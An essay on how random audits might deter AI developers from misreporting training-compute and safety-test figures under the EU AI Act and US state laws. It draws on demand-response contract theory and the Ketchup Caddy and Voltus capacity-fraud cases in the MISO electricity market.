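# Random audits and honest reporting: what demand-response contracts suggest for checking AI developers' compute and safety figures

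## AI developers' own figures, and the electricity contract they are compared with

Companies that build large AI models report figures to governments and the public, including how much computation went into training a model and how the model did in tests for dangerous abilities. The companies produce nearly all of these figures themselves, since they hold the hardware logs, training code and test records. A regulator could in principle rebuild every figure from those records, but it would need scarce specialists and access to material that the companies guard closely. Tax authorities face a similar problem, so they check a small share of returns and punish the false ones they find. Rare, random checks of AI developers would work on the same principle. Whether they would make honest reporting more profitable than false reporting depends on how much a developer gains from a false figure, how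 often a check exposes it and how large the penalty is.

Economists have studied a related problem in electricity supply. Some utilities pay customers to use less power when supply is short. To calculate the payment, the utility needs to know how much power the customer would otherwise have used, which the customer usually knows better than the utility does. In one contract, the customer reports that amount and the utility picks at random which customers must cut back. The less often it picks each customer, the less the customer gains by exaggerating.

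This result applies only partly to AI. A customer who exaggerates the number earns money from it only when the utility calls on them, while an AI developer benefits from a false figure for as long as nobody checks it. Rare calls therefore encourage honesty, but rare audits do so only if penalties are large and auditors usually detect false figures.

### Training compute and how developers estimate it

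Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs fit the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations.

Developers estimate the total; they don't count it operation by operation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act, describe a method based on hardware and a method based on the model's architecture. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

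C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran, in seconds, H is their peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that peak they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a common AI processor with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The Commission assumes the chips ran at half their peak and calculates a total of about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

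The architecture method needs no information about chips. For many language models a simple approximation does the job:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The factor is 6 because each parameter is used in roughly two operations per token when the model computes its output, and roughly four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust that parameter. By this formula, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

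Chip hours appear in logs and on bills. Utilisation is less certain but affects the estimate just as much. Had the chips in the H100 example run at 35% of their peak instead of 50%, the estimate would be 30% lower with every other input unchanged. The architecture formula avoids utilisation, but it holds for "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token, and many large models are not dense. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) identify complex architectures as a difficulty and see a need for standardised methods.

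The European Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute spent on evaluating the model does not count, nor does compute spent on exploratory research that only taught the engineers something. A larger exclusion applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a bigger one. The smaller model's total does not include the compute that trained the bigger model. A developer can therefore keep a quite capable model below a legal compute threshold without misstating anything.

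### Why legal duties hang on the number

Lawmakers want to identify the few models that might do exceptional harm, ideally before anyone has tested the finished model. Compute suits this purpose fairly well because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and developers can work it out in advance because they must reserve the chips before they start. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Any compute threshold is also open to dispute. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that drawing the line too broadly subjects relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation.

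The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and treats it as posing systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. Since developers plan their computing well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate reaches 10^25. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep monitoring its compute in case the total reaches 10^25 later. In the notification, the developer gives the figure to two significant digits and describes how it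 arrived at that figure. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission accepts the argument but later learns that it relied on substantially incorrect or misleading information, it can reverse the decision.

Providers report compute to two significant digits, even though they may use any estimation method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Suppose a training run took 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer reports 9.7 × 10^24. The report is below the legal threshold of 10^25, but the true figure is within the margin, which extends to 1.26 × 10^25. The Commission meant the margin for honest uncertainty and expects developers to document their assumptions, so the margin does not permit a developer to report a lower figure when it knows a better one. But a regulator who later learned only the true total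 could not distinguish that developer from one that made an honest error. In practice the margin acts as a tolerance band, within which a deviation draws no penalty, and for a report just under the threshold the band extends to about 1.3 × 10^25. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has had the power to fine since August 2026.

American states set the threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. Only a handful of models were above 10^26 in the summer of 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027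 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of developers with a compute figure worth checking may therefore grow quickly.

### What developers must publish about safety

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves harmfully. Evaluators typically give the model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, score its attempts, and compare the score with a warning level set by the developer. Developers usually publish the results in a system card (or model card), a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards.

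California's law, in force since January 2026, builds on that practice. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases one, and a system card containing the required information qualifies. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These larger developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models in-house.

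New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that amendments signed in March added the same transparency reports and dropped the original act's annual outside audit. The amendments also removed a clause that counted models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models themselves. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, though Latham & Watkins (2026) note that some of the Illinois duties do not apply until 2028. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists among its main departures from the shared template. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, also requires large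 developers to supply their risk summaries in machine-readable form, expressly to make it easier for others to verify claims about the models.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the California law into practice, describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims.

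Much less of this reaches the public in the EU. The AI Act requires providers of the largest models to carry out evaluations and to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, can request.

California, Illinois and New York all forbid some false statements. In California, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its own framework. California exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Greenberg Traurig report the same prohibitions in the Illinois law as enacted, and Davis Polk mention that New York's law prohibits certain false or misleading statements.

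That wording plainly covers a flattering summary of a bioweapons test, but it may not cover a low compute figure, which is on its face a statement about arithmetic. California and Illinois do not require developers to include training compute in their transparency reports. Cooley's account of New York's report does not list it either, although the New York regulator can add reporting requirements. Developers in these states therefore work out for themselves whether the law applies to them, and the standard report does not include their calculations.

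### Why a developer might shade the figures

Developers have the strongest motive to understate compute near a legal threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in Europe avoids the presumption of systemic risk and the duties that follow from it. In the American states, a developer just under 10^26 does not have to publish a transparency report, so one low compute figure can help it as much as many flattering test results. The motive is weaker far from the threshold. A developer whose model took 5 × 10^26 gains nothing under these laws by reporting 4 × 10^26, and would have trouble passing the figure off as 9 × 10^25.

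Developers have an incentive to make their safety results look better than the tests warrant. None of the three state laws forbids outright the release of a dangerous model, though New York's original act did before it was amended. The incentive comes from the developer's own framework, which California makes binding on large developers. A score above the framework's threshold can lead to extra safeguards, another round of testing and a postponed launch while a competitor goes ahead, and a score slightly below it avoids all of this. The developer also sets many of the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use, so it can get a less alarming result without reporting a false number. Reporting such a result is still a misreport if the developer knows it is misleading.

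These pressures are probably uneven, since alarming results can advertise a model's power and some developers like to boast about the scale of their training. Still, where money and deadlines depend on a figure, a regulator would be unwise to assume that the errors cancel out.

### Demand response and the baseline nobody can measure

Demand response means paying electricity customers to use less when supply is short. Grid operators have to match production and consumption from moment to moment, and on a very hot evening the last power stations they switch on are expensive to run. It may be cheaper to pay a cold-storage warehouse to run its freezers less for an hour. Each request to cut consumption is known as a call.

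The utility typically pays for the size of the reduction, which is the customer's baseline minus its metered use. The baseline is the electricity the customer would have used if the utility hadn't asked it to cut. No meter can record that, because meters record only what the customer actually used. Utilities instead estimate baselines from the customer's use on similar days or from comparable customers. These estimates miss things that the warehouse manager knows and the utility doesn't, which might include a warm delivery that morning or a hall shut for repairs.

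Suppose the utility asks the warehouse's manager how much electricity the warehouse would have used without a cut. The true figure is 400 kilowatt-hours, but the manager says 500 and then cuts use to 350. At 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, the warehouse collects $75 for a reduction of 150 kilowatt-hours, when the real reduction was 50 and worth $25. The utility can't detect the overstatement from the meter, which records only the 350 kilowatt-hours actually used.

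Economists call rules incentive-compatible if honest reporting is the reporter's most profitable choice. Paying on a stated baseline, with no other rules, fails that test. Many online auctions come close to passing it. The site asks each bidder for a maximum, then bids for them only as much as it needs to beat the runner-up. Suppose a second-hand bicycle is worth £60 to a bidder. Entering £45 would not reduce the price if she won, and she would lose the bicycle if somebody else stopped at £50. Entering £80 could leave her paying £70. Her best choice is to enter £60, and the site does not have to check what the bicycle is worth to her.

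A demand-response contract has to achieve something similar, because no later inspection can establish the true baseline. Training compute can be checked afterwards, because the run took place on particular chips over particular weeks and left records that an auditor can examine. The auditor has to know about the run, however, and Erben and colleagues treat undeclared runs as a verification problem alongside declared ones. For safety evaluations, an auditor can go through the test transcripts, but people outside the company mostly want to know what the model would do for a determined and skilful attacker. Like the baseline, this can only be estimated from the developer's own tests.

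## How a random-call contract makes an inflated baseline unprofitable

The warehouse manager who claimed 500 kilowatt-hours instead of 400 took no risk, because an exaggerated baseline cost the warehouse nothing on days when the utility didn't ask for a cut. A contract can change this by charging customers on those days for the electricity they said they would use. The customer then has to state a baseline without knowing whether the utility will use it to calculate a reward or a bill.

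Vuelvas, Ruiz and Gruosso (2018), in *Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs*, worked out a contract of this kind between customers and an aggregator, a company that signs up many electricity users and sells their combined reductions to the grid operator. It runs in five steps:

1. The aggregator announces the retail price r and a reward price w, which is at least as high as r.
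2. Each customer reports a baseline B and a lower level m, the amount they promise to use if called.
3. The aggregator picks customers at random, calling each with probability q.
4. Customers learn whether they have been picked and decide how much electricity, x, to use.
5. The aggregator reads the meters and settles the bills.

A customer who gets a call pays for the electricity used, receives w for every kilowatt-hour below the reported baseline, and pays a fine of w for every kilowatt-hour above or below the promised level:

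bill if called = r · x − w · (B − x) + w · |x − m|

(A called customer who uses more than B gets no reward, and the middle term drops out.) Everybody else pays for the reported baseline or for actual use, whichever is larger:

bill if not called = r · max(B, x)

Vuelvas and colleagues took this second rule from Chao's proposal that customers should "buy the baseline". Customers report only amounts of energy under this contract, while in many other designs they must also report what an extra kilowatt-hour is worth to them, which few households or businesses could do.

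### The customer's best report

The most profitable report depends on how much the customer values electricity. In the model, each additional kilowatt-hour is worth a little less than the one before, and γ is the rate at which the value falls. Without a contract, the customer keeps using power until the last kilowatt-hour is worth the retail price, r. The customer's total consumption at that point is the true baseline, b. At any other level of consumption x, one more kilowatt-hour is worth r + γ(b − x).

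The promised level is honest whatever the chance of a call. Using less than promised earns w in extra reward but costs w in fines, so the customer gains nothing. Using more forfeits w in reward and adds a fine of w. Called customers therefore keep their promise, and the best promise is the level at which the last kilowatt-hour given up was worth r + w, the price saved plus the reward earned. This gives m = b − w/γ. The reported baseline doesn't appear in the formula, so exaggerating it doesn't affect the promise.

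The baseline is harder. Suppose the customer overstates it by I kilowatt-hours. If a call comes, the overstatement earns w · I for nothing. If no call comes, the customer has to pay for I kilowatt-hours that they would not otherwise have bought. They may as well use them, and they do get some value from them, but less than the price. The first extra kilowatt-hour is worth almost r and each later one is worth less, so the total loss is γ · I²/2. (A firm that escapes an audit suffers no such loss.) On average, then, the overstatement earns

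q · w · I − (1 − q) · γ · I²/2

The customer should keep raising I until one more unit adds as much to the expected loss as to the expected gain:

q · w = (1 − q) · γ · I

which gives

I = q · w / (γ · (1 − q))

The overstatement shrinks as q approaches zero, but it never reaches zero, because a very small exaggeration costs an uncalled customer almost nothing and still earns the full reward price after a call. Vuelvas and colleagues therefore describe the contract as "asymptotically" incentive-compatible.

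The formula fails when calls are too frequent. Past a certain point, b + r/γ, the customer has no use for more electricity, and every further kilowatt-hour claimed costs an uncalled customer the full retail price r. The loss per kilowatt-hour can't rise any further. If the expected reward q · w is larger than the expected loss (1 − q) · r at that point, it stays larger however much the customer claims, and the best report is the highest the contract allows. This happens when

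q > r / (r + w)

A higher reward therefore means the aggregator can safely make fewer calls. The limit is one in two when the reward equals the retail price, and one in ten when the reward is nine times the retail price.

### A worked example

Vuelvas and colleagues consider a customer with a true baseline of 8 kilowatt-hours and a maximum of 16. The retail price is $0.26, a summer peak rate in San Francisco. The reward price w is $0.30, and γ is 0.05. The threshold is therefore 0.26/(0.26 + 0.30), or about 0.46. When called, this customer cuts consumption by w/γ = 6 kilowatt-hours, from 8 to 2.

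At q = 0.1, the best overstatement is (0.1 × 0.30)/(0.05 × 0.9), which is 0.67 kilowatt-hours, or 8.3% of the true baseline. The table gives results for other values of q.

| Probability of call | Overstatement (kWh) | Share of true baseline | Share of the real cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 3.9% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 8.3% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 1.50 | 19% | 25% |
| 0.40 | 4.00 | 50% | 67% |
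| 0.50 | 8.00 | 100% | 133% |

The paper's text gives the overstatement at q = 0.1 as 11% of the baseline, which doesn't follow from the paper's own formula. The figure matches q/(1 − q), which leaves out the factor for prices and preferences. It would be correct as a share of the real cut, since 0.67 is 11% of 6, and γ cancels out of that share. The aggregator can't see how much each customer values electricity, so it can't predict the overstatement in kilowatt-hours, but it can predict that a called customer's measured cut will exceed the real one by about a ninth.

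Exaggerating the baseline earns the customer little. At q = 0.1, the best exaggeration yields a net gain of 1 cent per event, because the customer earns 2 cents on average from calls and loses 1 cent when no call comes. Joining the programme honestly is worth 9 cents. Both gains shrink as q falls, and at q = 0.01 they total less than a cent per event. A customer might reasonably decide that this isn't worth the trouble of submitting a forecast.

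### The extra electricity is real

A customer who has claimed 8.67 kilowatt-hours and is not called will use all 8.67, having already paid for them. This wastes a little power when the grid is short of it, but it also makes the meter match the inflated baseline, so an inspector who compared the two would find nothing wrong.

The extra use by uncalled customers cancels out the cuts by called ones. Suppose ten of these customers sign up and the aggregator calls one. That customer cuts 6 kilowatt-hours, while the other nine each use an extra 0.67, which also comes to 6. Together the ten use 80 kilowatt-hours, just as they would have without the contract. The same happens at every call probability below the threshold, because the formula for I makes the average extra use per customer, (1 − q) · I, equal to q · w/γ, which is also the average cut per customer. With fewer calls, each uncalled customer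 exaggerates less, but there are more uncalled customers for every one who cuts.

So in this model the aggregator gets nearly honest reports but no overall reduction in demand, which is a serious flaw in a contract meant to reduce demand. How much this matters in practice depends on whether customers would use extra electricity they had already bought. A household with an air conditioner easily could, but a factory whose machines are already running at full capacity probably couldn't.

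### Exact honesty, at a price

*Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2020) assumes that customers are more like the factory. Each kilowatt-hour up to a customer's true baseline is worth the same fixed amount to them, which is more than the retail price, and any electricity beyond that is worth nothing. Customers who aren't called pay a fine of at least the retail price for each kilowatt-hour they use below their reported baseline.

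This makes even a small exaggeration costly for uncalled customers. For each kilowatt-hour they exaggerated, they must either buy one they don't need or pay a fine at least as large, losing at least r. The expected gain per exaggerated kilowatt-hour is q · w, and the expected loss is (1 − q) · r. The threshold is again q = r/(r + w). Above it, customers report the maximum, but below it any exaggeration loses money on average, so they now report their true baseline. Uncalled customers then use only that baseline, so the called customers' cuts are real savings for the grid.

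An aggregator that knows only the baselines has to overpay, though. It can't tell which customers would give up their electricity cheaply, so it must set a single reward high enough to persuade the most reluctant. In an example with typical Californian household prices, where customers value a kilowatt-hour at between $0.30 and $1.30, the reductions cost $1.51 per kilowatt-hour, compared with a theoretical minimum of $0.71 for contracts of this type.

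Muthirayan and colleagues get most of the way down to that minimum by asking customers for a second number, the value they place on a kilowatt-hour. The aggregator groups customers by this number and picks a group at random. Within the group, it calls the customers with the lowest stated values until it has enough reductions to meet its target. Each called customer's reward depends on the highest value stated by the customers the aggregator would have called if that person had not taken part. As in the bicycle auction, a participant's own number affects whether they are chosen but does not set their price. The aggregator also calls groups with higher rewards less often, which keeps everyone below the threshold.

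Under these rules, truthful reporting of both numbers is a dominant strategy, a customer's best choice whatever the other customers report. The cost in the example falls to $0.84. The proof assumes that customers don't know how the aggregator forms the groups. If they did, they might misstate their values to move into a group with better terms, and dealing with that requires a more complicated rule.

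### Customers who can't predict their own use

Both models so far assume that customers know their baselines exactly. Real customers don't know whether tomorrow will be hotter than forecast or whether they will be at home. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019) allow for this uncertainty in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* and return to asking customers for their baselines alone.

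An uncalled customer in their programme pays a fine that grows with the square of the gap between reported and actual use, in either direction. A gap of x costs x²/(2λ), so a smaller λ means a harsher fine. As in the contract of Vuelvas and colleagues, the value of electricity falls steadily with use. The paper describes this with a number d, which corresponds to 1/γ. The average overstatement is

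(d + λ) · q · w / (1 − q)

With an extremely harsh fine, λ is close to zero and the expression becomes the earlier formula for I. Only a lower chance of a call or a lower reward can reduce the overstatement below that level, because customers can avoid a fine, however harsh, by using more electricity. In the paper's numerical example, with a 10% chance of a call and a reward of 5 cents, customers overstate their use by roughly 2% to 3%, and simulations closely match the formula.

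Because their electricity use is uncertain, honest customers will often miss their own forecasts, and if they pay a fine each time, they may do better by staying out of the programme. Muthirayan and colleagues therefore add a tolerance band of width ε. To guarantee that customers gain by joining, the band has to cover their whole normal range of use. For a customer who averages 8 kilowatt-hours but may use anything from 6 to 10, that means 2 kilowatt-hours on either side.

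The band gives customers room to exaggerate. With it in place, the paper proves only that the average overstatement is no more than

(d + λ) · q · w / (1 − q) + ε

so the band may add up to its own width. In the example that is 2 kilowatt-hours, three times the overstatement that Vuelvas and colleagues' customer would choose at q = 0.1. The extra term does not shrink as calls become rarer, either. Someone designing such a contract has to choose between fining honest customers for the weather and leaving some exaggeration unpunished, and the less predictable the customers are, the worse the choice becomes. Vuelvas and colleagues suggest a tolerance band too, around the level that called customers promise, but don't work out what it would do to their results.

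*A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets* (Satchidanandan, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2022) proposes a contract with two reports instead of a single forecast. Each customer tells the grid operator the day before how likely different levels of use and cost are, and reports the actual baseline and cost only when a call comes. A penalty applies if the later reports depart from the probabilities declared earlier, so a customer can have an unusually high baseline on one day without being punished. The paper proves that truthful reporting is the best policy at both stages, for customers with any pattern of preferences. However, the contract is much more complicated, because a household would have to submit a probability distribution.

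### The cost of calling people rarely

If an aggregator calls each customer in one event out of ten, it needs about ten times as many customers as it will use at any one time. In Muthirayan and colleagues' 2019 programme, where q is the probability that a customer is called in an event, the operator recruits 1/q groups and calls one group per event. Each group is large enough to supply the whole reduction. In their illustration, the operator wants a reduction of 10 kilowatt-hours and each customer can cut half a kilowatt-hour. Twenty customers could supply this, but at q = 0.1 the operator has to recruit 200.

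Each recruit costs money for metering, administration and testing. As q falls towards zero, the number of groups grows without limit, and so does the total cost of recruitment. At q = 0 reports would be perfectly honest, but no customer would ever be called, and the scheme would require infinitely many customers.

The 2019 paper looks for a compromise by simulating a large power system that needs a reduction of 1,200 megawatt-hours at its peak. Lowering q saves the operator money on inflated baselines, but recruitment costs outweigh the savings below a probability of about 0.1 for customers resembling large industrial plants and about 0.2 for those resembling shops. At those probabilities, the household in the worked example would overstate its baseline by 8% and 19% respectively, so practical programmes would have to accept some exaggeration. The simulation also takes the system's peak load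 as given, so it leaves out the extra electricity that uncalled customers use to match their inflated reports, which would make the programme look worse.

Higher rewards lower the threshold for how often the aggregator can call each customer, so it has to recruit more people. In the 2020 paper's Californian example, the contract under which customers report only their baselines pays $1.15 per kilowatt-hour, against a retail price of $0.15, so the aggregator can call each customer at most 11.5% of the time. To obtain 100 kilowatt-hours from customers who give up 5 each, it has to recruit about 173 people rather than 20. Recruitment makes up about 35 cents of the $1.51 cost per kilowatt-hour.

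These costs have to be compared with those of baselines calculated from past use. California's grid operator averages a customer's use over the last ten ordinary days and adjusts the result for recent conditions. Customers can raise this baseline by using more electricity on the days that count. Muthirayan and colleagues calculate that the adjustment alone would lead their model customers to inflate the baseline by more than d · w. Under their own programme, with q = 0.1 and a harsh fine, the inflation would be about a ninth of that amount.

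Rare events do not by themselves prevent this kind of manipulation. Ellman and Xiao (2019), in *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines*, modelled a programme like one run by Consolidated Edison in New York, which pays $3 per kilowatt-hour, with about three events expected in a 150-day season. Their customer has a battery and can shift an extra kilowatt-hour into the hours that count towards the baseline for 2 cents. If the baseline is the average of the last five ordinary days, the extra kilowatt-hour raises it by a fifth of a kilowatt-hour, which is worth 60 cents at each event that uses that day. With a 2% chance of an event each day, the expected return is about 6 cents, so the customer inflates the baseline day after day. The utility then pays $4.50 for each kilowatt-hour of real reduction instead of $3. If the customer can guess from the weather when events are likely,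 the utility pays about $5.

The chance of an event in this programme is far lower than the 10% in the earlier examples, but exaggerating the baseline is still profitable because it costs this customer only 2 cents on an ordinary day, compared with a reward of $3. In the random-call contracts, customers who aren't called have to buy the electricity they claimed or pay a fine for not using it. A low chance of being called encourages honesty only when combined with such a charge.

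### Theorems, simulations and some British practice

There is real evidence that customers manipulate baselines calculated from past use. Ellman and Xiao point to a randomised trial and to legal settlements, and *Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?* (2021), a report on an energy-saving experiment, notes that researchers often observe it in studies that pay rewards. The evidence that random calls would stop the manipulation is all theoretical, consisting of theorems and computer simulations that assume customers maximise their profits. Vuelvas and colleagues simulated 1,000 random draws for each probability of call, which checked their algebra but could not show how people would behave.

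They acknowledge that ordinary consumers don't solve optimisation problems before deciding how much power to use, but expect a probability close enough to zero to produce honest reports anyway. That may be optimistic, because when the best lie earns a cent, customers have little reason either to lie or to work out an accurate figure. Careless reports could be further from the truth than calculated ones.

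*Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) studies a related market, where traders report their demand in advance and settle the difference later. It fits a model to traders' observed reports but tests its new payment rule only in simulation. Under that rule, traders' best reports move towards their true demand, and honest traders pay no extra charge.

No utility is known to have tested a random-call contract on real customers. The closest field experience comes from Britain, where some providers of flexible demand already state their own baselines. Aggregators did this in a trial called FUSION. *TRANSITION FUSION Baselining recommendations* (2023), by the engineering consultancy DNV, found that the aggregators liked the method because it was easy to apply to many kinds of equipment. They also admitted that their baselines needed to improve, and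 one made up for inaccurate figures by delivering more than it had promised. DNV did not analyze gaming, so the trial can't show whether self-reported baselines are honest.

Self-reported baselines have since come into regular use. SP Energy Networks' *Distribution Flexibility Service Baselining Guidance* (2025) lets providers nominate their own figures, but relies on accuracy standards and a written justification of the method to keep them reasonable. In Britain's wholesale market, according to Faversham House's *All about that baseline* (2026), companies that trade customers' flexibility can also nominate baselines using their own methods. Nomination is attractive enough that nobody has proposed an alternative to the standard formula, although the rules allow it.

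Little is known about whether these companies exaggerate. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, has published work on software that flags suspicious baselines. The project found little data on what gaming looks like when a provider's baseline varies from one period to the next, and recommended collecting as much real data on such baselines as possible and recording any suspicious incidents.

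## When the call is the only check: payments for capacity that did not exist

The random-call contract discourages exaggeration because uncalled customers have to pay for the extra electricity they claimed. Capacity programmes have no such charge. They pay customers a regular sum for being ready to cut their use in an emergency, whether or not one comes. A customer who can't cut anything can collect this money until a call or a test shows that they can't.

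| | Customer is called | Customer is not called |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated baseline in a random-call contract | The lie pays: the reward covers a cut that never happened | The lie costs: the customer buys electricity they didn't need |
| Invented capacity in a capacity programme | The lie costs: no cut arrives, and penalties follow | The lie pays: the regular payment arrives as usual |

As calls become rarer, inflating a baseline becomes less profitable and inventing capacity becomes more profitable. A false figure from an AI developer resembles invented capacity, except that the check is an audit instead of a call.

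The first row of the table assumes that customers can't arrange their own calls. Some could under the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which manages the grid across the central United States. One MISO programme paid participants for cuts they offered into the energy market, and offers at a very low price were almost certain to be accepted. MISO left the accepted hours out of the baseline, assuming that use in those hours was unusually low. A factory that typically used 75 megawatts (MW) and sometimes 100 could therefore offer a 25 MW cut in every hour except its busiest ones. Its baseline rose to 100 MW, and MISO paid it for a 25 MW cut whenever it ran as usual. MISO's independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, investigated. Its *2021 State of the Market Report for the MISO Electricity Markets* (2022) found that less than 6% of the $37.8 million paid out in 2021 was legitimate.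 The monitor recommended that participants state their expected use in advance, and that MISO pay on that figure whenever it is lower than the calculated baseline.

### How Ketchup Caddy sold cuts that nobody had agreed to make

MISO buys most of its demand response through a capacity programme. Each spring it holds an auction for the year beginning on 1 June, and the winning sellers, which include aggregators, receive weekly payments. Around 2019, each customer had to be able to sustain its promised reduction for four hours and respond to at least five calls a year.

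Philip Mango created Ketchup Caddy, a Texas company, to sell a ketchup holder for cars. He had once worked for an aggregator, and in 2018 an acquaintance at another demand-response company told him that it was enrolling customers without their knowledge and keeping all the money. Mango copied the idea, according to *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets.

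Mango's friend Todd Meinershagen, a programmer, wrote a tool to collect customer records from the website of Ameren Illinois, a power company. The tool tried millions of random account numbers to find real ones. Mango chose customers from the results and registered them with MISO. He never contacted any of them, though he let Meinershagen believe he was signing them up.

MISO wanted evidence that each customer could cut its use, but it accepted a "mock test" on paper. Meinershagen searched the records for an hour or two in which a customer's use had dropped, and made graphs of the weeks containing its highest and lowest hours. The drop might have been caused by a lunch break or a broken machine, but the test presented it as a reduction that the customer could repeat on request. MISO rejected some of the registrations because another company had already enrolled the same customers, but checking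 for double counting couldn't reveal that a customer had never heard of the programme.

Ketchup Caddy sold 211.1 MW in the 2019 auction, 303.2 MW in 2020 and 372.3 MW in 2021. MISO paid it weekly from June 2019 to October 2021, and the two owners split the total of just over $1 million. Mango told investigators that he had expected something to stop them during the long process of entering the market, and when nothing did, he took that as permission (Hale 2024, S&P Global).

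Other suppliers lost far more than Ketchup Caddy gained. At FERC's request, Potomac Economics reran the three auctions without the invented capacity and found that the false offers had lowered the price for every seller in the affected areas, costing them $17.6 million in total. The offers also left MISO counting on reductions that would not have come in an emergency.

An anonymous tip to MISO's hotline ended the scheme. MISO passed the tip to FERC, whose staff opened an investigation in April 2021. Ketchup Caddy sold its largest amount of capacity in that month's auction, and the payments continued until MISO removed the company from the market in October.

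### How often MISO called

MISO did not call its emergency resources between 2007 and 2017. For April 2017 to June 2021, Potomac Economics counts eight calls in MISO's southern region and three in the Midwest, where Ketchup Caddy's supposed customers were. A Midwestern participant could therefore expect about one call every 17 months.

According to Utility Dive, FERC's staff reported that the fraud went undetected because MISO had called no curtailments during Ketchup Caddy's three years and had required only mock tests. But MISO did make at least one call in that period. *IMM Quarterly Report* (Patton, 2021), the monitor's review of summer 2021, describes an emergency in the Midwest on 10 June for which MISO called up 2,500 MW of these resources. Voltus (2021), an aggregator, announced that its customers had delivered more than 400 MW that day.

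MISO had over 11,000 MW of such resources across all its regions, so the June call may not have reached Ketchup Caddy's customers. Even if it did, it could not have led to the discovery, because the investigation was already under way.

Even a call that did reach them might not have made the fraud obvious. Patton calculates that the Midwest had more than 10,000 MW to spare for most of the June emergency, so losing 372 MW would hardly have affected the grid. Somebody would have had to compare each customer's meter readings with the reduction it had promised. In a real shortage, a call would have exposed the missing capacity too late for MISO to replace it.

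MISO also paid for capacity from energy efficiency, such as better lighting, which lowers demand permanently but can't be called on. Sales grew from 98 MW in 2017 to 650 MW in 2020. Potomac Economics audited them in early 2021 and found that virtually all the claimed savings came from ordinary products that people would have bought anyway. MISO confirmed the findings and disqualified the only seller. Without waiting for an emergency, the audit removed more false capacity than Ketchup Caddy sold in any year.

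### Penalties after the fact, and the Voltus settlement

In December 2024, FERC fined Ketchup Caddy $25 million and Mango $1.5 million. It also ordered Mango to repay his half of the proceeds, $506,502, plus interest. Meinershagen had already repaid the other half in a 2022 settlement. FERC's guidelines base a company's fine on the harm it caused, which here meant multiplying $17.6 million by 0.8 to 1.6, after a reduction for cooperating.

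Together the fines are about 26 times what the scheme earned. The larger one probably cannot be collected, because Ketchup Caddy passed all its income on to its owners. The threat of a fine also did little to deter Mango, who testified that his acquaintance had said the practice carried "no repercussions, only profit".

A month later, FERC settled a case over a similar practice at Voltus. The company and its former chief executive, Gregg Dixon, accepted a statement of facts but neither admitted nor denied the alleged violations. Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025), Voltus agreed to return $7.1 million in revenue and pay a $10.9 million penalty. Dixon agreed to pay $1 million and leave the board.

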